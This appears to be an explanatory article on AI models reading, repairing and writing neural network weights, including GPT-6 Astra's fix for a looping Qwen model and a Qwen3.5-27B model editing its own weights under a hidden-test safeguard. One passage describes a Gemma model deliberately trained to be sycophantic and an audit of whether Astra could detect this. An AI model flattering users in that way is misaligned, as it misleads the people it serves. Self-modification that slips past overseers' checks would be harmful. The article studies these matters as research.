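Suppose 90 percent of one school's graduates become politicians, and 10 percent of another's. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended the first school to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for the second, the chance that they are a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 percent. To calculate this, the Bayesian model needs a measure of how strong the evidence for the new fact is. Hase and colleagues counted each edit either as 1,000 new sentences or as just enough sentences to make the new fact 95 percent probable.

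The experiment made 5,000 test edits to the transformer with a rank-one LoRA update. The transformer learned the requested facts, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, the transformer's answer matched the Bayesian model's in only 1 percent of cases. Before the edits, their answers had matched on 97 percent of these second facts.

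An unclear request can't explain this failure. The training text stated people's occupations directly, so the transformer could memorize them without using the link to their schools. The text also included no examples of an occupation changing because a school had changed. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better. An editor with access to the Bayesian answers could also have changed the occupation with a second edit.

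Most of the failures in the ripple-effect and multi-hop tests also involve questions with definite answers, so vague requests do little to explain today's low scores. Vagueness would matter more with a much better editor, which would get the clear consequences right and fail mainly where the request leaves the answer open.

The Bayesian test has a right answer only because its designers specified the evidence, its strength and the links between facts. An ordinary edit request includes none of these. A capable editor could probe the model for its background beliefs and choose the most plausible world in which the edit is true, and its choice would often be sensible. But the weights contain no record of which world the requester had in mind, so this limit comes from the request. Retraining has the same problem, since a thousand new documents that only place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would not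 establish what stands in its place in Paris.

The gap is widest for invented facts, and Hase and colleagues point out that almost all editing tests replace a true answer with a false one. If the tower had really moved, the question of what replaced it would have a true answer, and news reports would probably mention it. An editor without those reports would instead be limited by missing information.

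## What happens when a capable AI model does the editing?

The editors in most of these tests were formulas, which handle every request the same way. A capable AI model can instead run the network, look for the cause of a fault, try a change and test the result. On November 2, 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published eight experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, repaired or wrote neural networks. In the best-known experiment, Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

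### How Astra stopped a model from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a "thinking" mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a fault its documentation warns about. On MATH-500, 93 percent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python and run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or texts. The prompt named looping as a possible problem but did not say how to fix it, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*.

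In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the search from the complete logs that the MIT group released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained normal reasoning, and the other covered the same content but kept repeating itself. Astra ran the model on all eight texts and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It then averaged the vectors for each kind of text, subtracted the normal average from the repetitive average, and scaled the difference to length 1. This vector, u, is the direction in which the residual stream shifts when the model loops.

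Astra then edited the second matrix of the MLP block, W, which is also the matrix that ROME changes. Its output is a weighted sum of its columns:

Wh = Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

In this model there are 3,584 columns with 1,024 entries each. The number uᵀwⱼ measures how hard column j pushes the residual stream toward looping when hⱼ is active. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple of that push:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

With α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, a column that used to push by 0.1 toward looping pushes by 0.5 away from it. Neither edit changes what the column writes in any other direction.

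Astra chose the columns and the strength by trial and error on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| All columns, push toward looping removed (α = 1) | 33% |
| All columns, push reversed at equal strength (α = 2) | 43% |
| All columns, push reversed at double strength (α = 3) | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, push reversed at five times the strength (α = 6) | 55% |

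Each figure comes from a fresh batch of problems, so small differences between them mean little. The random-direction control shows that disturbing these two layers isn't enough by itself to stop the loops. Astra kept the last edit in the table, which changes the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changes 131,072 weights across the two layers.

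This is a rank-one edit, like ROME's, but ROME needs a detector that responds to one fact and not to millions of others. Astra only had to change a general behavior of the model, so a much less selective detector was enough.

The edit also helped beyond competition mathematics. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 13.8 to 67.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 21.0 to 62.3 percent on the instruction-following test IFEval. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell to 33.1 percent. The attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, of which Astra spent 4.7 waiting for a service outage to end.

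Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, counts this among the post's solid results because it rests on many test problems and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs and retested it. Astra's reliability as an editor is much less certain, since Takehi and colleagues made only one attempt at each budget. With 25 runs of the model instead of 50, the edited model scored only 14.1 percent on MATH-500. More runs did not always help, as its IFEval score of 39.9 percent was lower than the 49.0 percent Astra achieved with 10 runs. A second attempt with 50 runs might have given a very different result.

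### Cheaper ways to stop the loops

Astra found the direction u in 15 minutes. Choosing which columns to change, and by how much, took about 8 hours. Barry noticed that this second step is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

Write the edit as ΔW = uvᵀ, so that at token t it adds v·hₜ times u to the residual stream. Barry labelled tokens from the model's own answers as looping or productive and asked for a v that meets two sets of conditions:

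v·hₜ ≤ −δ for looping tokens

|v·hₜ| ≤ ε for productive tokens

The first set of conditions requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push while the model is reasoning well. The program looks for the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to make most entries zero, so it also picks the columns. No v could satisfy every condition, so the program allowed violations, with a penalty for each.

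Each solution took about a minute. When Barry kept only the eight most important columns per layer and solved the problem again, the result matched Astra's edit while changing only an eighth as many weights. Another version did nearly as well using a simple repetition detector to sort the tokens and supply the direction, so no language model took part. Finding the best edit can be intractable in general, but little of that difficulty remained here once someone had chosen the layers and the direction. Barry took the layers from Astra's edit, so the linear program didn't replace the whole diagnosis.

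Barry also reports that a steering vector does the same job. Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering in which the steering strength depends on the current activations. They improved on the edit by training the vector that sets this strength. They found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's real answers. In Barry's tests this advantage was small, perhaps because the linear program could make up for a worse direction by choosing better columns.

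Gradient training can fix the loops too. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers to other problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4 percent to between 39.0 and 45.5 percent after 2 to 9 minutes on one graphics chip. Fifty training examples were enough. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised accuracy only to 16.3 percent.

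Most of the change was to weights that multiply a nearly constant entry of the activations in each of the first three layers. Because this entry is nearly the same for every token, its weights act as a bias, which this model otherwise lacks. Syed got the same accuracy without changing the weights, by adding three fixed vectors to the residual stream.

The simplest fix is to turn thinking off, which is the model's default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 percent with thinking off and the same token limit.

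| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None, thinking on | 0 | 7.0–7.9% |
| None, thinking off | 0 | 44–52% |
| Astra's edit | 131,072 | 48.1%, 50.9% and 52.1% in three tests |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% |
| Syed's trained edits | up to 139,750 | 45.6–45.7% |
| Astra's edit plus a trained edit at half strength | up to 270,822 | 62.2% |

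Three groups measured the same edit by Astra and got results 4 points apart, so most of the differences between the fixes are too small to matter. The exception is the last row, where two complementary edits together beat Astra's edit alone by 10 points while using half as many tokens. The combination also scores well above the unedited model with thinking off, so thinking helps this model once it no longer gets stuck. At shorter token limits, the trained edits did far better than Astra's. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and the same scoring, they reached 39.5 percent and Astra's edit reached 6.7 percent.

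In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a skilled researcher would have taken the same steps as Astra: write looping and normal texts, compare the activations, find the weights responsible and weaken them. Goedecke thinks AI models will speed up AI research more by improving training than by editing weights, just as they are more useful for writing source code than for patching compiled programs. Goedecke also describes the loops as starting after 32,000 tokens, but that was where the tests cut the answers off.

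The comparison with a skilled researcher seems right, and it weakens the MIT post's claim that these abilities go well beyond what one would expect from humans. But an AI can remove a limit of the method without outperforming the best researchers, as long as it finds edits that existing formulas miss. Astra diagnosed and repaired the fault without anyone telling it which layers, texts or strengths to use.

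### Reading weights without running the network

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complains that the MIT post mixes two techniques. In some experiments, Astra received a small network's weights as text and had to answer without tools. In every experiment on a real language model, it wrote Python programs, and to repair Qwen it also ran the model. Honnibal argues that a single technique that worked in both settings would imply a deep understanding of weights, but Astra's success with code doesn't show that it can read a language model's weights directly.

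The tool-free reading tests used networks that were much easier to read. In each of four tests, Astra was given the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game, and it named the game correctly every time. It also correctly named the shape that each of three small image generators produced.

The games were easier to recognize than this suggests. Each input stood for one square of a grid and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke used three lines of Python to plot the size of the first layer's weights for each square. In the plot for Breakout, the player appears as a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Maier similarly notes that the image generators' last layer connects directly to pixels, so its weights already look much like pictures of the shape.

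The task doesn't need a leading model either. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, gave the same prompts to an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model recognized Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man after 46 to 65 minutes of reasoning on each. Doing this much arithmetic in text is impressive. However, these tests mainly show that models can read the first and last layers, where weights connect to inputs or outputs with known meanings.

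In a harder test, Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers from three small language models that had each learned a different language, leaving only the middle layers. Astra could analyze the remaining weights with Python but not run the models. It named the right language in all six attempts, though its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. It also had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the heads identified by measurement in all three models. Maier considers this the strongest part of the experiment because the right answer was known, but notes that Astra used a method human researchers had already published.

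Astra failed when it had to find a behaviour rather than a mechanism. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Given only the weights and Python, Astra did not detect the sycophancy in any of four attempts. The researchers then let Astra choose up to 16 texts and see which tokens the models attended to in them. Astra picked the sycophantic model in three pairs out of three, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

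The weights completely determine those attention patterns, so Astra had the information it needed but couldn't work out from the weights alone what the model would do. An editor with the same restriction would struggle to remove sycophancy, since it couldn't tell which model was sycophantic.

### A model that edits its own weights

In these experiments, a very capable model worked on much smaller networks. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, edit itself. In each session, the model had its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python environment that blocked gradient computation. It could run itself 20 times, either to record its activations or to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds.

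The setup also supplied two functions that together perform most of the edit Astra had to devise. One calculated the direction between the average activations of two groups of texts, and the other weakened a chosen direction in a matrix. The instructions also told the model to study its unfinished answers and test any edit at several strengths. The model still had to choose the texts, layers and strength, and decide whether an edit was worth keeping.

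In an early session, the model found that the answers it finished were usually right, but it often ran out of tokens before finishing. It first tried changing its late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, but this made matters worse in its tests. It then moved to layer 8 and removed 5 percent of the direction between the two groups. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent, a small gain that was barely statistically significant.

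Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on problems hidden from the model, and the model chose whether to submit or withdraw it. They report all of the first eight sessions under these rules.

| Session | Edit | Change in accuracy on the 490 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a timing parameter raised in 7 layers | +0.5 points, not significant |
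| 2 | a measured direction reversed in layer 63 | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | none kept | – |
| 5 and 6 | withdrawn after the hidden test | – |
| 8 | the same timing parameter raised slightly in 48 layers | +6.6 points |

The two larger gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for session 8 runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points, and the researchers chose the problems and the statistical test in advance. Eight of the 490 problems were reworded practice problems, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

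The claim that the model kept getting better over eight sessions is weaker. Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. The accuracy of the "model in use" rose because each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the three edits happened to come in order from worst to best. If the order were random, this would happen one time in six. A fourth edit could have replaced the best one with something worse.

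The hidden test wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. It limited answers to 4,096 tokens to save time, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the hidden test, but only the session 8 edit helped much in the final evaluation. The test did stop the model from submitting two edits that had almost no effect.

Two of the eight self-editing sessions produced a clear improvement, and two earlier sessions under slightly different rules led to no submitted edit. It is unclear how much reasoning the best edit needed. It added 0.5 everywhere to a parameter that affects how quickly old content fades from the running summary of the text kept by the model's linear-attention layers. A short program that tried a few uniform shifts might have found the same edit, so giving such a program the same 20 runs would be a good control.

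### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because it is a poor editor or because its weights contain no fault that an edit can fix. To separate these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model. They replaced eight rows of one MLP matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as widely spread as the matrix's normal entries. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

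The model first suspected the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight size in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in every other. The model reduced every weight whose size exceeded 15 times the median to that limit, in the damaged matrix and in 19 others it wrongly suspected.

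The repaired copy solved 33.0 percent of the test problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the original model. The repair also worked on images, although the editing model had tested it only on text. On six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3 percent, the repaired copy 70.2 percent and the original 84.3 percent.

The fault was easier to repair than it sounds. While choosing the damage, the researchers also tried noise of 20 and 60 times the normal spread, and neither did much harm. The repair left no damaged weight larger than about 10 times the normal spread. So the model only had to reduce the noise, without recovering what the rows had stored. The repaired rows had almost no correlation with the original ones.

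In a follow-up test with only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0 percent of the problems, almost as many as the original model. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from the unnecessary changes to the other 19 matrices, which were based on the mistaken part of the diagnosis. The editing model had found the right matrix but did not test that change separately from the rest.

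### Why the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters from one family. None improved itself or repaired its damaged copy.

The 2B model made no edit. About nine in ten of its programs crashed when it worked on its own weights, and at one point it described itself as a text model without weights to edit. The 4B model added random noise to its weights. In 17 tests, the edited version solved no problems while the original solved 40 to 50 percent, but the model kept adding changes to the failing edit and withdrew them all only at the end. The 9B model also added noise, but it tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect any harm. It submitted its edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 percent to zero.

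In the repair task, the 9B model could obtain the relevant measurements but had difficulty interpreting them. It wrote a program that printed the spread of the weights in every MLP output matrix, and the damaged matrix's spread differed from the others by a factor of eight. The model did not comment on the difference.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The pattern is plausible, but each smaller model had only one complete session per task, and the 27B model often ended a session with nothing to submit. The self-edit comparison is also uneven. All four sizes had one session with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, and in that session the 27B model withdrew its edit too. It succeeded in sessions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, where shorter answers let it run more tests. The smaller models had no such sessions. The repair task is a fairer comparison because all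 the models worked under the same limits.

### Did any edit do more than remove an obstacle?

Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit could uncover an ability but not add one the model lacked, and they do not claim that Astra taught Qwen any mathematics. When Astra edited an ordinary copy of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, to improve it, the model's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. One failure with one very small model is weak evidence for such a general rule, but it fits the other results.

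The self-edits of the 27B model follow the same pattern. The model became more accurate because it finished more answers before running out of tokens. Before editing, it finished 66.4 percent of its answers and got 57.2 percent of all answers right, so about 86 percent of its finished answers were right. After the edit from session 8, it finished 73.9 percent and got 63.8 percent right, which is again about 86 percent of finished answers. The edit from session 2 gives the same figure.

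The newly finished answers could come from harder problems, in which case keeping the same success rate would require some extra skill. But in the examples Fan and colleagues show, the model had already found the answer and failed to stop, in one case repeating a single sentence 549 times.

Astra's edit worked, which shows that the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B were not too entangled with its reasoning for a clean edit. Lack of skill at finding edits was therefore a limit of the method, and AI models have now partly removed it. Neither Takehi and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues asked an AI to change a fact, so their experiments don't show whether an AI editor could make thousands of factual edits without interference, or work out everything that should follow from each one.

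The repair of a car controller is the best candidate for something more. Takehi and colleagues trained a network with about 172,000 weights to drive a simulated car. In one task, the car had to back up before it could jump over a strip, and the controller failed in all 256 attempts. Astra received the weights as text and a recording of one failure, and had no tools. In a single reply, it changed 3.5 percent of the weights, and the car succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

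Maier considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit. Unlike Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems with thinking switched off, this controller had never completed the task. Astra may have added the ability to reverse, or the controller may already have had that ability and the edit only made it reverse at the right moment. Testing whether the original controller ever reversed in other situations would help distinguish between these explanations.

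## Can editing give a network an ability it lacks?

To improve a network's performance, an edit can either *release* an ability, by making the network use a computation its weights already contain, or *add* one, by supplying a computation or knowledge the weights lack. Astra's repair of Qwen released an ability, since the model could already solve many of the same problems with thinking turned off.

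A higher test score after an edit isn't enough to show whether the edit added an ability or exposed one the network already had. If the unedited network succeeds with another prompt or setting, it already has the ability. The size of the edit is another clue, because a tiny change can't add much new knowledge.

### Better reasoning from 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest change that would make a language model better at mathematics. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by the formula

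W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, S and V come from the matrix's singular value decomposition and cover only its two strongest components. The P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂, …, and many matrices can share the same numbers.

With 13 such numbers for the whole model, reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever led the model to right answers when it attempted problems) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. A table in the same paper lists the model at 88.2 percent before this training, so the real gain may be only a few points. The average over six mathematics tests, which is better evidence, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 numbers, compared with 55.2 percent after training all 7.6 billion parameters.

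Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for roughly ten isolated facts. That small size strongly suggests that training released an ability the model already had, but doesn't prove it, because some algorithms are also very short. However, TinyLoRA couldn't have written out an algorithm in those numbers, since random matrices determine what each one changes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Larger models also needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the gain, which is what we would expect if they had more ability to release.

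Training on worked solutions was much less effective at this size, reaching only 83 percent on GSM8K. A worked solution contains many details that are irrelevant to getting the answer right, and this kind of training pushes the network to store them all. The reward in reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, but that information is about whether the answer is right.

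Steering vectors can have a similar effect. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to add to the residual stream. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0 to 87.2 percent, the same as when they trained all its weights. In every other test, steering came within 7 points of full training or beat it. One base model rose from 0.6 to 73.8 percent, but the scoring required a particular answer format, so part of that gain probably came from learning the format.

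Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. They assume that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features, a view that *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes as widely held. This is plausible because the vector is the same for every problem, so the frozen weights must do all the calculation that depends on the problem. But a steering vector can also switch neurons on or off, and a new combination of active neurons could in principle compute something new. The vectors for Llama-3.1-8B contain 131,072 numbers, so the argument that the edit is too small to hold a new ability is much weaker here than for TinyLoRA.

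*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator. Training steering vectors with reinforcement learning produced larger gains than training the full model the same way. After supervised training on particular subjects, though, a LoRA update of the same size recovered more of the gain than steering vectors did. This would make sense if the supervised training had added information about the subjects.

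Training found all these changes, so they prove that small edits exist but not that an editor could derive them directly. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) searches for TinyLoRA's few numbers without gradients. It uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new setting based on the results of earlier trials, so it still depends on test runs.

### How an algorithm becomes weights

People wrote networks by hand long before anyone could train large ones. McCulloch and Pitts chose every connection in small networks to make them compute logical functions (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, 2026). In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that produces transformer weights from programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. The same year, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues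 chose the weights of a transformer so that running it in a loop would execute programs, such as a calculator. In *Weight-Space Micromachines* (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on that project, recalls the process as "quite painful".

The greatest common divisor is a good example of how this works. An old method replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), over and over, until only one number is left above zero. That number is the answer. Three neurons can perform one step:

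r₁ = max(0, A − B), r₂ = max(0, B − A), r₃ = max(0, A)

The next pair is (r₁ + r₂, r₃ − r₁). At least one of r₁ and r₂ is zero, so their sum is the difference between A and B. Subtracting r₁ from A leaves the smaller number. Starting from (12, 18), the network produces (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and then (6, 0), which no longer changes. Every nonzero weight is 1 or −1, and anyone who knows the method can write them all down without data.

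Mehta and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write a network that runs this method by repeating a block of three neurons 1,000 times. With the three neurons above, 1,000 steps are exactly enough for 999 and 1, the pair below 1,000 that needs the most steps. The pair 5,000 and 1 would need about 5,000 steps, so the network has the ability only for numbers of limited size.

Opus made two attempts at each of 13 such tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and could revise the network's weights after seeing the score. Each of the 26 attempts produced a network that got all 2,000 new examples right. The smallest networks with a perfect score on the practice examples had a median of 166 parameters.

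### Game-playing networks written from nothing

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra for networks that play three simple video games. As Honnibal notes, all the weights start at zero, so there is nothing to read and no old knowledge to damage. Astra had each game's rules and source code and wrote the weights in a single reply, without tools. Maier compares the scores of Astra's networks with those of networks that Takehi and colleagues trained using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for 500 million steps.

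| Game | Astra's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

The trained networks were probably weak baselines. Goworek and colleagues mention that another group's tuned version of PPO scored 679 on Breakout, although it may have been scored differently.

For Go on a 9×9 board, Astra could write code, and its network had about 1.5 million weights. Without any test runs, the network won 54 to 55 percent of its games against two small trained networks, but only 26 to 43 percent against a network of equal size trained on 20.5 million games. Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra a budget of 50 test runs, which *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes as batches of 128 games. With these, Astra produced a network that won 81 to 84 percent of its games against the small networks and 70 to 79 percent against the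 equal-sized one.

Goworek and colleagues worked out what the Breakout network does by having two language models translate its weights into Python, without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network ignores the bricks. Two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

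So Astra had designed a program and expressed it as weights. It did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else, so it wasn't recalling a published network. But when the researchers asked models for ordinary Python programs instead, every model's programs scored higher than its networks.

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested this on 20 unpublished games. Language models received each game's source code, with about half of its levels withheld, and wrote weights for a network with 57,289 parameters. After feedback on the visible levels, the networks written by the model Astra completed 56 percent of attempts at the withheld ones. When Astra could also design the network, the figure rose to 90 percent. Its Python programs completed nearly all attempts.

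The 57,289-parameter network scored at most 11 percent on the hidden levels when trained on the visible ones. It had enough capacity, since it reached 90 percent when its training included the hidden levels. But the comparison between writing and training is unfair because, as Lehmann points out, the language models could read the rules in the source code, while training had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game.

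The written networks are also fragile. In a sample of 18, random changes of about one ten-millionth of the typical weight size cut success from 51 to 31 percent. The first stage of PPO training cut success to 4 percent instead of refining the ability.

### Adding parts to a trained network

Adding an ability to a language model is harder than making a network that only plays Breakout, because the language model's weights are already in use. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, three leading language models tried to improve existing models on ARC, a set of school-level science questions with four options each. In 48 of 87 attempts, they changed less than 1 percent of the weights, and in 43 of those 48, accuracy stayed within a point of the original. In another 30 attempts, they overwrote the model with a system of their own, usually when the original scored close to chance.

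Papailiopoulos avoided the problem by having Claude Code, a coding agent, attach small modules to language models without changing their original weights. Each module stays off until it is needed, and until then the model's calculations are bit-for-bit identical to the original's. Claude ran the model, looked for failures that followed a pattern, wrote a module to fix them and kept it if the score went up. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, this raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 41 to 55 percent, and on IFEval from 13 to 35 percent.

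Some of the modules clearly add an ability, such as a calculator that raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100 percent. Others are closer to releasing an ability the model already has, such as one that detects a likely mistake and makes the model reconsider, and one that chooses among the model's own attempts. The benchmark gains come from both kinds. They may not carry over to other tasks, because Claude was finding and filling gaps in the model's performance on a particular test.

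Extra parameters prevent interference only while the module that contains them is off. Once on, the module can change the model's activations, so it requires a test that turns it on only for the right inputs. ROME's detector does the same thing with a single dot product, but a separate module can use a much more selective test.

Kim's language model takes this approach to facts. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, an external layer stores each new fact as a record containing the subject's name, a key and the answer. The record takes effect only if the exact name appears in the last 64 tokens and the model's current activations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the key. The layer then raises the right answer's score above all others.

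After 10,000 sequential edits, the model gave 99.9 percent of the new answers, and 97.4 percent when the questions were paraphrased. It kept 98.2 percent of its answers to unrelated questions, and its perplexity rose by 0.003 percent. Fine-tuning and LoRA ruined the model, which then recalled at most 36.3 percent of the edits.

Kim's external layer is a form of external memory. Like a ROME edit, it works in only one direction, because a question that doesn't name the subject can't trigger the record. Kim used an external layer because writing facts into the model's own tables failed. The model uses the last few tokens to look up entries in those tables. Just before an answer, these tokens usually come from the wording of the question rather than the subject, so different facts would share the same entry.

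### What the editor has to know

An edit can contain only what the editor knows or can extract from data. Let T be the knowledge a task requires, K what the editor knows, and D everything it examines, including the old weights. The editor computes the new weights W from K and D, perhaps with some random choices, and therefore

I(W; T) ≤ I(K, D; T)

Here I(X; T) is the number of bits of information X contains about T. The same inequality holds for training, but D is usually very large.

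Calculation can make existing information usable, though it can't supply missing information. The rules of Go are short and fully determine which moves are best, so an editor who knows them has, in principle, all the information needed. Astra still did far better with test runs, which gave it a practical way to find out which of its ideas worked. The weakness of its first network therefore came mostly from the limits of search.

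Handwriting is different because no short rule determines how people draw a 9. This is why Astra did so badly when it wrote a digit classifier without seeing any images. Opus had a similar problem with language tasks. Its best network for judging whether a film review is positive used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for words such as "not". Mehta and colleagues report that the language networks needed about 190,000 parameters, over 1,000 times as many as the algorithmic ones. On one of the four tasks, recognizing paraphrases, the network did worse than always giving the most common answer.

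An editor can make up for missing knowledge by examining data. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set the 5,994 weights of a digit classifier without fitting or searching. Claude never saw an image, but after each of 50 attempts it learned how accurately the network classified 10,000 training images and which digits the network confused.

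In the best of three runs, Claude began with hand-drawn templates and got 71 percent of the test images right. It then used 22 of its attempts to measure how often different strokes and shapes occurred in the training images. At step 31 it rebuilt the classifier from those measurements, raising accuracy to 89 percent, and it finished at 91.3 percent. The other two runs reached 88.3 and 91.2 percent.

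This is some evidence that Astra's earlier failure came partly from a lack of data. But Claude's first attempt, before any feedback, was much better than Astra's average of 49.6 percent, so the network design or the editor's skill must matter as well. The final result was about as good as 50 steps of gradient training. By then the procedure was much like training, because Claude repeatedly took measurements on the data and then changed the weights, although it chose each change by reasoning.

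The tables in Kim's model make the distinction even less clear. A program designed by Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, counted patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text, such as which token tends to follow the last few. The resulting tables make up 97 percent of the model's stored bytes, and filling them took no gradient steps. A network of 103 million parameters then learned through gradient training how much to rely on each table. The combined model had a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a similar network without tables.

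The language model wrote only the counting program, though Kim describes the tables as weights that a language model wrote. Nearly all the information in them came from the text. For a model that predicts each token from the previous two, counts give the probabilities that best fit the text, so one pass of counting can replace training. The comparison also favours the table model because the program counted text that the network didn't train on, which gave the table model more than four times as much text.

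Language models can even process the data while they reason. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a language model that can't run code or test the network reads a complete table of data, then writes every weight of a network meant to predict new rows. This method needs no optimizer, but the model still has to find the patterns in the examples, and the data must fit in its context.

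### Can the editor write in what it already knows?

A sceptic could reply that if the editor is a leading AI model, it may need no new data, because it has already learned much of the missing knowledge from an enormous amount of text.

Editing can add an ability fairly well when the ability depends on knowledge that the editor can put into words. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Claude Opus 5.5 saw ten sample questions from ARC and then wrote thousands of science facts into a model of its own design. After four rounds of revision, the model answered 54.4 percent of the test questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, and the best small network trained from scratch on 3,358 ARC questions got 32.7 percent. Without using any data, Opus also wrote networks that sorted news articles by topic with about 84 percent accuracy. Gradient training from random weights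 needed thousands of labelled articles to match that accuracy.

But a small language model with ordinary pretraining and some fine-tuning got 82.1 percent on ARC. Opus could presumably do at least as well on school science, so most of the gap came from its difficulty turning what it knew into weights, not from missing knowledge. Opus's model mostly matched each question to a single stored fact and did not chain facts together. Storing the facts in a transformer made the result worse, apparently because of interference. On a related task with written answers, Opus had packed about 2,800 answer words into 58 dimensions. The same scoring rule got 0.37 out of 1 without interference and about 0.25 inside the transformer.

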